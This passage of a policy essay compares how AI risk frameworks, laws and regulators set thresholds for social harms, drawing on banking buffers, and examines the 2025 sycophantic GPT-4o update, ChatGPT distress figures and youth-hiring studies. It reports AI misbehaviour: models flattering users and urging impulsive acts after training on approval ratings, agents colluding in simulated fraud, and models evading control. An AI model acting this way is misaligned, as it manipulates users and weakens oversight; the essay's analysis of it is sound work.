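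Singer and his co-authors wrote a guide to implementing the law, not an audit of companies' conduct in its first year. They say California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. All three needs concern verification or risks already on the short list. In their summary, they do not recommend extending the definition to discrimination or jobs. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, though the group's call for more independent checking goes against developers' immediate interests.

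From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish reports on the incidents it is told about. Johnson (2025), writing for the California news organisation CalMatters, points out that these reports will be anonymous. Readers may learn that several models evaded control, but not which companies made them. They could use the reports to judge whether the state's list of harms is long enough, but not whether a particular developer's thresholds worked.

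New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choice of scope now affects more than one state. Proposals in the US Congress vary more widely. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, so they focus on what a model might do. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a broader assessment in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would have the Department of Energy study loss of control and weapons, but also threats to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market.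 A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Warner would require large employers to report the jobs they cut because of AI.

### What Britain dropped and what it still studies

The British government changed its scope by changing the remit of a public body. When it set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it included societal impacts among the subjects the institute would evaluate, alongside dangerous capabilities, security and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

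The government dropped bias because it wanted the institute to work on security and crime, not because bias was too hard to measure. Changing the names on identical job applications is an easier test than finding out whether a novice could make a weapon. A government can legitimately set such priorities, but OpenAI had a different reason for leaving out nuclear weapons, which was that it could not get the information it needed.

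The institute has continued to study some effects on society, including political persuasion and, with Microsoft, the use of chatbots in sensitive conversations. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information around the 2024 election. In randomised trials, people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots leave voters worse informed, although trials lasting a few minutes cannot measure the effects of years of use.

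The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covered emotional reliance. In a survey of about 2,000 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Use does not by itself show harm, and some of these people may have had nobody else to talk to. To say what level of use should cause concern, a government would need to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use AI.

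These studies follow harms further along the causal chain than a capability test would. The renaming therefore removed some kinds of harm from the institute's work, but the institute still studies the effects of the rest beyond the model itself. None of this work on social effects sets a threshold at which a company or ministry has to act. In July 2025 the chairs of the EU's Code remarked that the institute had recruited world-leading experts even though it had no regulation to enforce. The institute can report its findings to the government and the companies, which decide how to respond.

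### Did wide wording produce usable thresholds?

Manipulation is the fairest test of the companies' frameworks, because it is the only social harm for which the EU's Code always requires measurable tiers. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation, and Google has published a level without numbers. The Code lets companies publish a summary of their framework and give the full version to the AI Office, so OpenAI may have given the Office more detail. Even then, outsiders could not check whether a model had reached a given tier.

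The Code requires less for other social harms, and the results from these companies have been no better. It lets companies use other criteria instead of tiers, which makes sense for harms that capability tests don't suit, such as job losses, but they can also do this where a test would be straightforward.

A developer could promise to retrain any model that rated job applications more than one percentage point lower when the name suggested that the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. Before release, it could compare the model's scores on 10,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. This threshold would meet all four conditions, because the developer would set it in advance, could measure the result and controls the training. The test would not show what happens when an employer combines the model's rating with its own prejudices. The Code allows a company to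 adopt such a rule but does not require it unless the company first decides that discrimination is specific to the frontier.

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control have more developed thresholds, but mostly not because of the law. Anthropic and OpenAI had written thresholds for weapons in 2023, before the AI Act or SB 53 became law. The laws made it harder for companies to abandon them. A developer that signed the Code cannot remove cyberattacks from its framework just because its new model performs well in the tests, and a large developer in California must publicly explain any material change to its framework.

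The broad wording has had more effect on reporting and on the organisations that use AI. The Code's incident rules cover breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to mental health, which SB 53's rules do not. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require some organisations to assess how high-risk systems affect people's rights, and the Commission is consulting on a template, as Uuk reports. The EU has therefore made developers responsible for assessing frontier capabilities and left many rights assessments to the organisations that use their models. The Center for Democracy & Technology's objections to this division still apply.

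Defenders of the EU's approach can fairly say that four months of enforcement is too short to judge it. The AI Office already has the power to ask each developer for its tiers on manipulation and its reasons for leaving out discrimination. If the companies replied with measurable limits, the broad wording would have achieved something that voluntary frameworks had not. If they replied that no meaningful limit exists, the AI Office would have to propose one itself or accept that the Code requires a measurement nobody knows how to make.

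## Whether broad assessments have produced thresholds

In July 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory measured how well groups of AI agents could work together to defraud people. They decided not to set a limit on the result, although they had already used their framework to set limits for several other dangers. Their decision points to a weakness in the broad position, which is that a framework can list a social harm, and even measure it, without specifying when to act.

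### Green, yellow and red zones

The laboratory, a non-profit research body, wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Systemic risks here are roughly what scholars mean by the term, risks that arise from interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions.

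For each risk, a model falls into one of three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for routine deployment with monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk falls. The yellow line between the first two zones is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable outcome. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) is the source of this idea and presents yellow lines as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's.

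Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) contains the first results, for 18 models from seven developers in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line. Only one of the seven areas, collusion between AI agents, was systemic. The table shows how the researchers set the yellow line for collusion and three other areas.

| Area | Basis for the yellow line | Result |
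|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Human experts' test scores and target refusal rates | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion | A 60% success rate, proposed after the tests | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Self-replication | A safety score of 0.4, proposed after the tests | Several models in the yellow zone |
| Collusion | None | No zone assigned |

To study collusion, the researchers built a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. The fraudsters could post publicly, send private messages to victims and plan together in private. When DeepSeek-R1 controlled the fraudsters, they defrauded 41% of the users. When the researchers stopped the fraudsters from cooperating, the figure fell to 17%. In the main experiment, no other model defrauded more than 17% of users, even with cooperation.

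In the comparison, more than half of the fraud depended on the agents working together, which a test of a single agent would miss. But the researchers decided against a threshold because systemic risk also depends on people and society, which a measure of the model's capabilities cannot fully represent.

That is a good reason not to declare a model safe based on the simulation, but a weaker reason to go without an early warning, which can rest on partial evidence. For example, the laboratory could have set a rule placing a model in the yellow zone if cooperation raised the share of users defrauded by at least ten percentage points. It would first have needed to fix the length of the simulation, because in a separate run another model, DeepSeek-V3, defrauded 13% of users after 50 steps and 18% after 100.

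### How the other lines were drawn

The framework classes persuasion as misuse, but of the risks for which the laboratory set a threshold, it is the closest to a social harm. Nearly 9,000 people discussed topics such as nuclear power and self-driving cars with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The researchers counted any shift in the intended direction, even one point, as a success. The nine models' success rates ranged from 41% to 63% of conversations.

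The researchers then proposed a yellow line at 60%. Because they chose it after seeing the results, it fails the first condition for an actionable threshold for those nine models, though it could work for later ones. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed 60% when trying to persuade people. The researchers still placed most models in the yellow zone because eight out of ten passed 60% when trying to persuade another AI model.

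The AI was easier to persuade than people were. It moved in the intended direction 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% for people. A test on people is therefore better evidence about public opinion, and by that test most of the models belong in the green zone. The same finding casts doubt on the collusion results, because the victims there were also AI agents, which may have been more gullible than real users.

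The red line for persuasion is severe or autonomous mass manipulation. The researchers acknowledged that they could not test for this in a single conversation and called for longer studies with many agents in realistic settings. Suspension, the framework's strongest consequence, therefore depends on a measurement that does not yet exist.

The lines for biology and chemistry started from human experts' scores, which are a better basis because they do not depend on how the tested models perform. The method of combining the scores is less convincing. The yellow line for chemistry is a safety score of 51.3%, the average of five tests. Three measure dangerous knowledge, where a lower score is safer, and two measure how often the model refuses harmful requests.

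Suppose a model scores 80% on all three knowledge tests and refuses every harmful request. Its safety score is (20 + 20 + 20 + 100 + 100) ÷ 5, or 52%, so it stays in the green zone, even though human experts scored only 43.3% on the test of chemical-weapons knowledge. If the developer publishes the model's weights, other people can retrain it to stop refusing, and it will still have the knowledge. The laboratory described its lines for biology and chemistry as preliminary and said they needed more detailed threat modelling.

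### Whom the lines bind

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model approaching a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight before work proceeds, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on development or release. But the laboratory was mostly testing other organisations' models. Claude Sonnet 4 was already on sale when it crossed the persuasion line, and the laboratory could only recommend safety reviews and limits on certain uses.

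Later documents from the same groups have concentrated on narrower risks. A February 2026 update to the tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It omits collusion, but it also omits biology and chemistry, so the missing collusion tests do not show that the laboratory has given up on systemic risk. Concordia AI's monitoring platform started with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold.

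The framework reached version 2.0 in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the areas for which the framework specifies red lines: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. None of these is systemic as the framework uses the term.

Tse and his co-authors work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and they wrote their framework for models whose weights anyone can download. They left out systemic risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes such risks worse. Yet under accidents, they describe how a flaw in a widely used model can spread to all the products built on it and cause correlated, cascading failures. They add that a company hosting its own model can fix such a flaw for everyone at once, whereas users of a downloaded model may never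 install the update. This is a systemic risk in the scholarly sense, and by their account open weights make it harder to correct.

Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in the threshold itself. A release exceeds the threshold when the danger from the model, its likely users and its setting is greater than society can absorb, so the same model may be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable elsewhere. They recommend an overall judgement and don't propose a test for each factor. Even a perfect test of one country's resilience would not be enough, because people everywhere can download the weights. A cautious developer would have to judge the release by the least prepared country the model was likely to reach.

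Their zones do lead to definite decisions. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. In August 2026, Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 by giving vetted security partners access first, then opening the model more widely, and publishing the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

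This is the clearest release decision connected with the Chinese frameworks. However, Z.AI announced it three months before the open-weight framework appeared, so the framework describes the practice and did not cause it. Z.AI cited dual-use risk, the narrow concern that the same abilities could serve both attackers and defenders.

### Monitoring for gradual effects

Jobs and education get more attention in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and contributors to the report came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei as well as from universities and research groups abroad. They sort problems by how urgent they are and how serious the consequences could be, which gives four kinds of response:

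- Urgent problems with local effects, such as a wave of fraud, call for rapid containment.
- Widespread effects that build up slowly call for long-term monitoring and early adjustment.
- Urgent dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse call for testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance.
- Everything else calls for routine management and periodic review.

Most social effects fall into the second group. The paper proposes tracking them across occupations, population groups and settings, then adjusting training, teaching and support for people who change jobs. It sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences. Even this deliberately broad assessment therefore sets thresholds only for severe and irreversible dangers, much as the companies' own frameworks do.

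One of the report's examples is a Bank of Korea finding that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those losses, or 94%, in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring, and South Korea also has fewer young people each year. A labour minister would have good reason to worry about these figures, but no rule for whether to act at 50,000 lost jobs or at 250,000.

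Another example comes closer to a usable threshold. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, an AI tutor that could give direct answers improved students' results in practice sessions. After losing access to it, these students scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never had it. An education ministry could set a rule in advance that schools may buy a tutor only if, in a similar trial, it lowers later exam scores by no more than 5% compared with a control group. The harm is social, but it appears within months, and researchers can assign the people affected to groups.

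Monitoring also requires someone to collect reports. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In most of these countries, the government would have to build a reporting system before it could set a threshold on reported incidents.

China also has an official AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the country's main internet regulator guided its development, and two bodies under that regulator, one for technical standards and one for computer emergencies, released it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. Version 3.0, from September 2026, distinguishes risks within the technology, risks in its application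 and risks that derive from its use. A national regulator could turn such a list into binding limits more easily than a research laboratory could, but a non-binding framework leaves that step to later rules.

### Two references that were not meant to set limits

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of the broadest official lists of risks, the Generative AI Profile. It covers twelve, including help with weapons, confident false statements by models, bias, damage to the information environment, harm to privacy and environmental effects. The Profile also notes risks beyond any single system, such as effects on labour markets, and suggests more than 200 actions for organisations.

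The Profile is voluntary and was not meant to define how much harm is unacceptable. NIST's parent framework leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, because a hospital and a games company may reasonably accept different errors. The Profile does advise organisations to set minimum thresholds for approving a deployment and to plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable, but two organisations could follow this advice equally well and set very different thresholds.

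At least one legislature has drawn on the Profile. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the Profile or a similar recognised framework. The defence depends on how the company manages risk rather than on whether any of the twelve harms has passed a stated level.

A voluntary list is also easy to shorten. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework. No measurement had shown that these problems were smaller than people thought. The government could still have removed a numerical threshold with legal consequences, but it would have had to explain what was replacing it.

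The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, including effects on the labour market and on people's autonomy, but makes no policy recommendations. It describes thresholds set by others and sets none of its own. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they require testing and how much margin they leave below a threshold. Some companies would delete a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause development.

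Tse and colleagues cite the report for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, and the World Internet Conference uses it as evidence on cyberattacks. The report has therefore influenced what experts and officials believe, which may well matter later. It would be unfair to fault the report for not setting a threshold, since nobody asked for one. But neither document is evidence that broad assessment produces thresholds.

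### What happened when the law required broad assessments

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a better test, because it has legal force and several years of history. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks from their services every year, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. Companies must reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish the results.

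The Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users determines who has to do an assessment, but the Act has no equivalent figure for how much election interference or compulsive use is too much. Each company decides how to measure a risk and whether its response is adequate, and the European Commission can challenge those decisions.

Companies published the first large set of assessments in November 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of non-profit organisations, analysed them in March 2025. It found that companies focused on what users post and paid less attention to risks from their own design choices, such as how they recommend content. Companies also provided too little data for outsiders to judge whether their safeguards worked, and showed little sign of having consulted the people affected.

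These critics campaign for stronger rules, so they were likely to find fault with the assessments, but the Commission has raised similar objections. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products inaccurately because it relied on general industry information rather than details of its own marketplace. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling and autoplay could harm its users. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time children spent on the app at night.

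One case did end with a product leaving the market. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, exchangeable for rewards such as gift cards. The law requires a company to submit a risk assessment before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks the law covers, and TikTok had not done so. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

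The Commission could act because a required document was missing, without proving that the programme had made anyone addicted or deciding how many addicted users would be too many. A rule of this kind meets the four conditions fairly well. The law set it in advance, officials can check whether an assessment exists, and they have the power to act if it doesn't. Officials must still judge which features are likely to have a critical impact. The rule also stops helping once a company submits an assessment, even a poor one, because officials must then argue about its quality, as they did with Temu.

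Those arguments take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's design in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding. By the end of 2025 it had imposed one fine under the Act, €120 million on the social network X, for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The duties X breached are specific enough for an official to check one at a time. The broad duty to reduce risks to society has led to investigations and some changes, but the law's clearest results have come from its narrower requirements.

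### A threshold for a whole banking system

Banking regulators have a threshold for a harm that no single company causes. When banks across a country lend too much, the whole system becomes fragile and many borrowers may fail together, even if each loan looks sound. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up extra capital while lending is growing unusually fast, and regulators let them use it to absorb losses when trouble comes.

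The indicator is the total credit to households and businesses as a percentage of GDP. A regulator compares this ratio with its long-term trend, which comes from a statistical filter that smooths out short-term movements. The difference between the two, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap. Under the Committee's 2010 guidance, the buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from a gap of 10 points upwards. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, counted more heavily if they are riskier. Between 2 and 10 points, the buffer rises in a straight line:

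Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Suppose a country's ratio is 156% and its trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, halfway between 2 and 10, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion in risk-weighted assets would need an extra €2.5 billion of capital. Banks normally get up to a year to raise it. A bank that falls short can keep operating, but faces limits on paying dividends and bonuses.

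The Committee chose 2 and 10 by looking at past banking crises. It set the lower figure so that banks would have two or three years to build capital before a crisis, and the upper figure so that the buffer would reach its maximum before the worst crises.

Economists have criticised the indicator since the start. Repullo and Saurina, in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011), pointed out that the gap tends to move in the opposite direction to economic growth. In a country with €1,500 billion of credit, a GDP of €1,000 billion and a trend of 148%, the gap is 2 points and the buffer is zero. If a recession cuts GDP by 8%, the ratio rises to 163% with no new lending. The trend hardly moves, so the formula sets the buffer at the full 2.5% just when banks need their capital to cover losses.

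The credit-to-GDP gap is also less certain than its formula makes it look. Edge and Meisenzahl, in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the error came from estimating the trend, because a regulator can't easily tell at the time whether a rise in lending is a temporary boom or a lasting change.

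Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, defended the gap in 2014 as a reliable single warning indicator of banking crises across many countries. They stressed that it was a guide for building up the buffer and that regulators should use other evidence to decide when to release it. The Committee had likewise told regulators in 2010 to combine the formula with judgement and explain their decisions.

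Regulators routinely set buffers above or below what the formula gives. China's gap reached about 30 points in early 2016, three times the level for a full buffer, but China had no buffer in force. By mid-2024 Britain and the Netherlands had buffers of 2%, although their gaps were well below zero, where the formula gives no buffer. Their trends still reflected the heavy borrowing before 2008, which made later lending look low. Many regulators now also want some capital in reserve during normal times, in case of a shock unrelated to credit. The Basel Committee supported that practice in October 2022.

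The release in March 2020 was also a departure. As the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut the buffer from 1% to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It did not wait for the credit figures, which would have taken months to arrive and might have been misleading.

Regulators set the buffer by judgement, but the formula still constrains them. In the EU, national authorities must calculate the formula's result every quarter and publish it alongside the rate they chose and their reasons. If the formula gives 1.25% and the regulator chooses 0.5%, critics can see both figures and the stated reason for the difference. They cannot make the same comparison for a government that only monitors AI's effect on jobs.

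### Why banking has a threshold and AI does not

The most obvious difference is the available data. The Bank for International Settlements publishes the gap for more than forty economies, and many of the series go back decades and include several crises, so researchers could check which levels would have given a warning. The nearest AI equivalent is the OECD's count of incidents, which the World Internet Conference puts at about 2,700 in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The OECD collects them from media reports, so the count could cross a threshold just because newspapers covered AI more.

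Regulators also agreed on an indicator despite its faults. They could argue about whether a gap of 6 points was dangerous because they all calculated it the same way. But no other body has adopted the figure that Shanghai AI Laboratory's fraud simulation produces. Even with better data, somebody would still have to persuade governments or companies to use the same measure.

Banking authorities could act on every bank at once. When a country raises its buffer, foreign banks that lend there generally have to meet it too, up to 2.5%, so borrowers cannot avoid the rule by borrowing from foreign banks. The regulator does not have to show which bank caused the excess lending. This avoids the problem of the ten AI models whose small effects on cyberattacks add up even though no developer has broken its own limit.

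Finally, the buffer changes in proportion to the gap, which makes a poor indicator more tolerable because small measurement errors lead only to small errors in the response. If a regulator misjudges the gap by one point, the buffer is wrong by about 0.3 percentage points, which costs banks something but is easy to correct. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has no sliding scale, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 determined whether the company's duties changed.

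Some social harms already have thresholds that trigger a response. In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme gives unemployed people up to 13 more weeks of payments when unemployment in their state passes a set level. States can adopt a further rule that raises the maximum to 20 weeks if the rate reaches 8% and is well above its level in recent years. Both rules apply regardless of what caused the job losses.

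A similar rule could apply to AI companies. A government could track losses from impersonation fraud, which banks already record, and compare them with their trend. If losses were 10% above trend, every company selling synthetic speech would have to verify the identity of its heaviest users. At 30% above trend, it would have to verify every user. The government could apply the rule without working out which company's product was used in each fraud, but it would need authority over all the sellers and several years of consistent figures to choose sensible thresholds. The rule would miss criminals who run a downloadable voice model on their own computers, so banks would have to act too, for instance by delaying unusual payments when losses were high.

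## Harms of 2025 and 2026 that capability assessments did not cover

Without such a rule, whoever first notices a harm that no safety framework covers is left to deal with it. Three developments in 2025 and 2026 suggest the consequences of narrow scope: chatbots that encouraged distressed users, a fall in the hiring of young people, and a surge in cyberattacks by people using AI. The chatbots are the only case in which a longer list of risks would clearly have given a developer grounds to stop a release.

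### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, called sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

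OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

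Before OpenAI launched the update, it did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results. It went ahead with the launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both.

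No safety framework covered the problem. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, and OpenAI's checks for severe risks covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that same month, but keeping it would probably not have helped, because that category measured how well a model could change people's minds and the flattering model mostly agreed with what they already thought.

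A simple threshold could have caught the problem. OpenAI could have written 1,000 messages in which a user describes a reckless plan or a false belief, and counted how often each version of the model endorsed it. Suppose the old version did so 10% of the time and the new one 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 11 percentage points, so a rule against releasing any update that endorses such messages over 3 points more often than the version it replaces would have stopped the release. OpenAI controlled the launch, and could have set the rule in advance and measured the result within days.

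OpenAI has since adopted a looser version of this idea. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions. This gives testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI can still decide that they are not strong enough to block a launch.

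### Measuring distress

OpenAI then turned to users already in difficulty. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to pass sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, along with test results for an updated version of GPT-5.

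| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

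For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a week, 0.15% is 150,000 people. The groups overlap, and the estimates depend heavily on the detection method. If 150,000 of 100 million users show signs of suicidal intent, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everybody else would flag 135,000 people correctly and about 499,000 by mistake. OpenAI compares the difficulty to screening for a rare disease and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

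These shares do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the users they include would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

The test scores are more useful for a release decision because they describe the model's answers. An automated grader marked over 1,000 conversations in each area. These were deliberately difficult, so the scores do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The scores are also based on OpenAI's own definitions of a good answer, which it had used to train the model. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, and they show smaller improvements, though against a different model. Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. That much disagreement could explain a gap of one or two points between models, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 27% to 92%.

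OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm before releasing models, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had those benchmarks by October, after consulting more than 170 clinicians.

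A social harm had therefore become partly measurable, outside the company's safety framework. This weakens the case that measurability is a fixed property of a risk, since tests appeared soon after a company decided to pay for them. But OpenAI had chosen the part of the harm that was easiest to test. A developer can grade a model's reply to someone who says they prefer it to real people, but cannot tell from the grade whether that person will see less of their friends a year later.

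The new tests also fall slightly short because OpenAI did not announce a score below which it would withhold a model. It could easily add one, for example by requiring that at least 90% of answers in each area be acceptable on a fixed set of conversations that it keeps out of training.

Research on harms that capability assessments leave out may also strengthen safeguards for the risks they cover. In 2026 OpenAI described a method for recognising danger that becomes clear only from signals spread across many messages over time. It applies the method to self-harm and harm to others, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Such reuse could ease Meta's worry that a long list of risks would dilute its efforts.

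In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, an AI companion service, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. More lawsuits followed over the deaths of users who were minors. The first lawsuit came six months before the GPT-4o update, so developers already had reason to test how their chatbots treated vulnerable people. Lawsuits can compensate families and make other companies more careful, but only after somebody has been hurt. Compensation also depends on the company being able to pay, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

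### Young people's jobs

A developer can read its model's replies but cannot see whom its customers decide not to hire, so economists need employers' records to study hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll data covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, from firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the rest.

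Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and rose by about 10% in the other. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Base pay hardly changed, whereas Edlich and Slok had found slower wage growth and no effect on employment. The two studies cover different workers and use different methods, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a government wanting a single indicator would have trouble choosing between them.

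Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they accounted for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. The education result is hard to interpret because AI may reproduce what people learn from textbooks and so affect educated workers most.

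French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by France's central bank in October 2026, examined permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures, which cover January 2019 to March 2026. Since November 2022, hiring had fallen by 28% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Employers made about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists.

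Fewer young people left these jobs too. Contract endings fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Suppose an exposed occupation used to hire 1,000 young people a year and lose 1,000. With these changes, it would hire 720 and lose 770, so it would shrink by only 50 people a year, but graduates would find 280 fewer openings. This may partly explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

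Statistics Canada, by contrast, found that young people were having more trouble getting hired but that AI was not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). An earlier study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI.

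A fall both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could do little suggests a general slump. France had some of this too, since hiring fell by 7.5% in the second group. The difference between the two groups could be due to AI, and it was large in France and the United States. Canada may differ because its firms adopted AI more slowly or faced a different economy, or the American and French differences may have other causes. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI.

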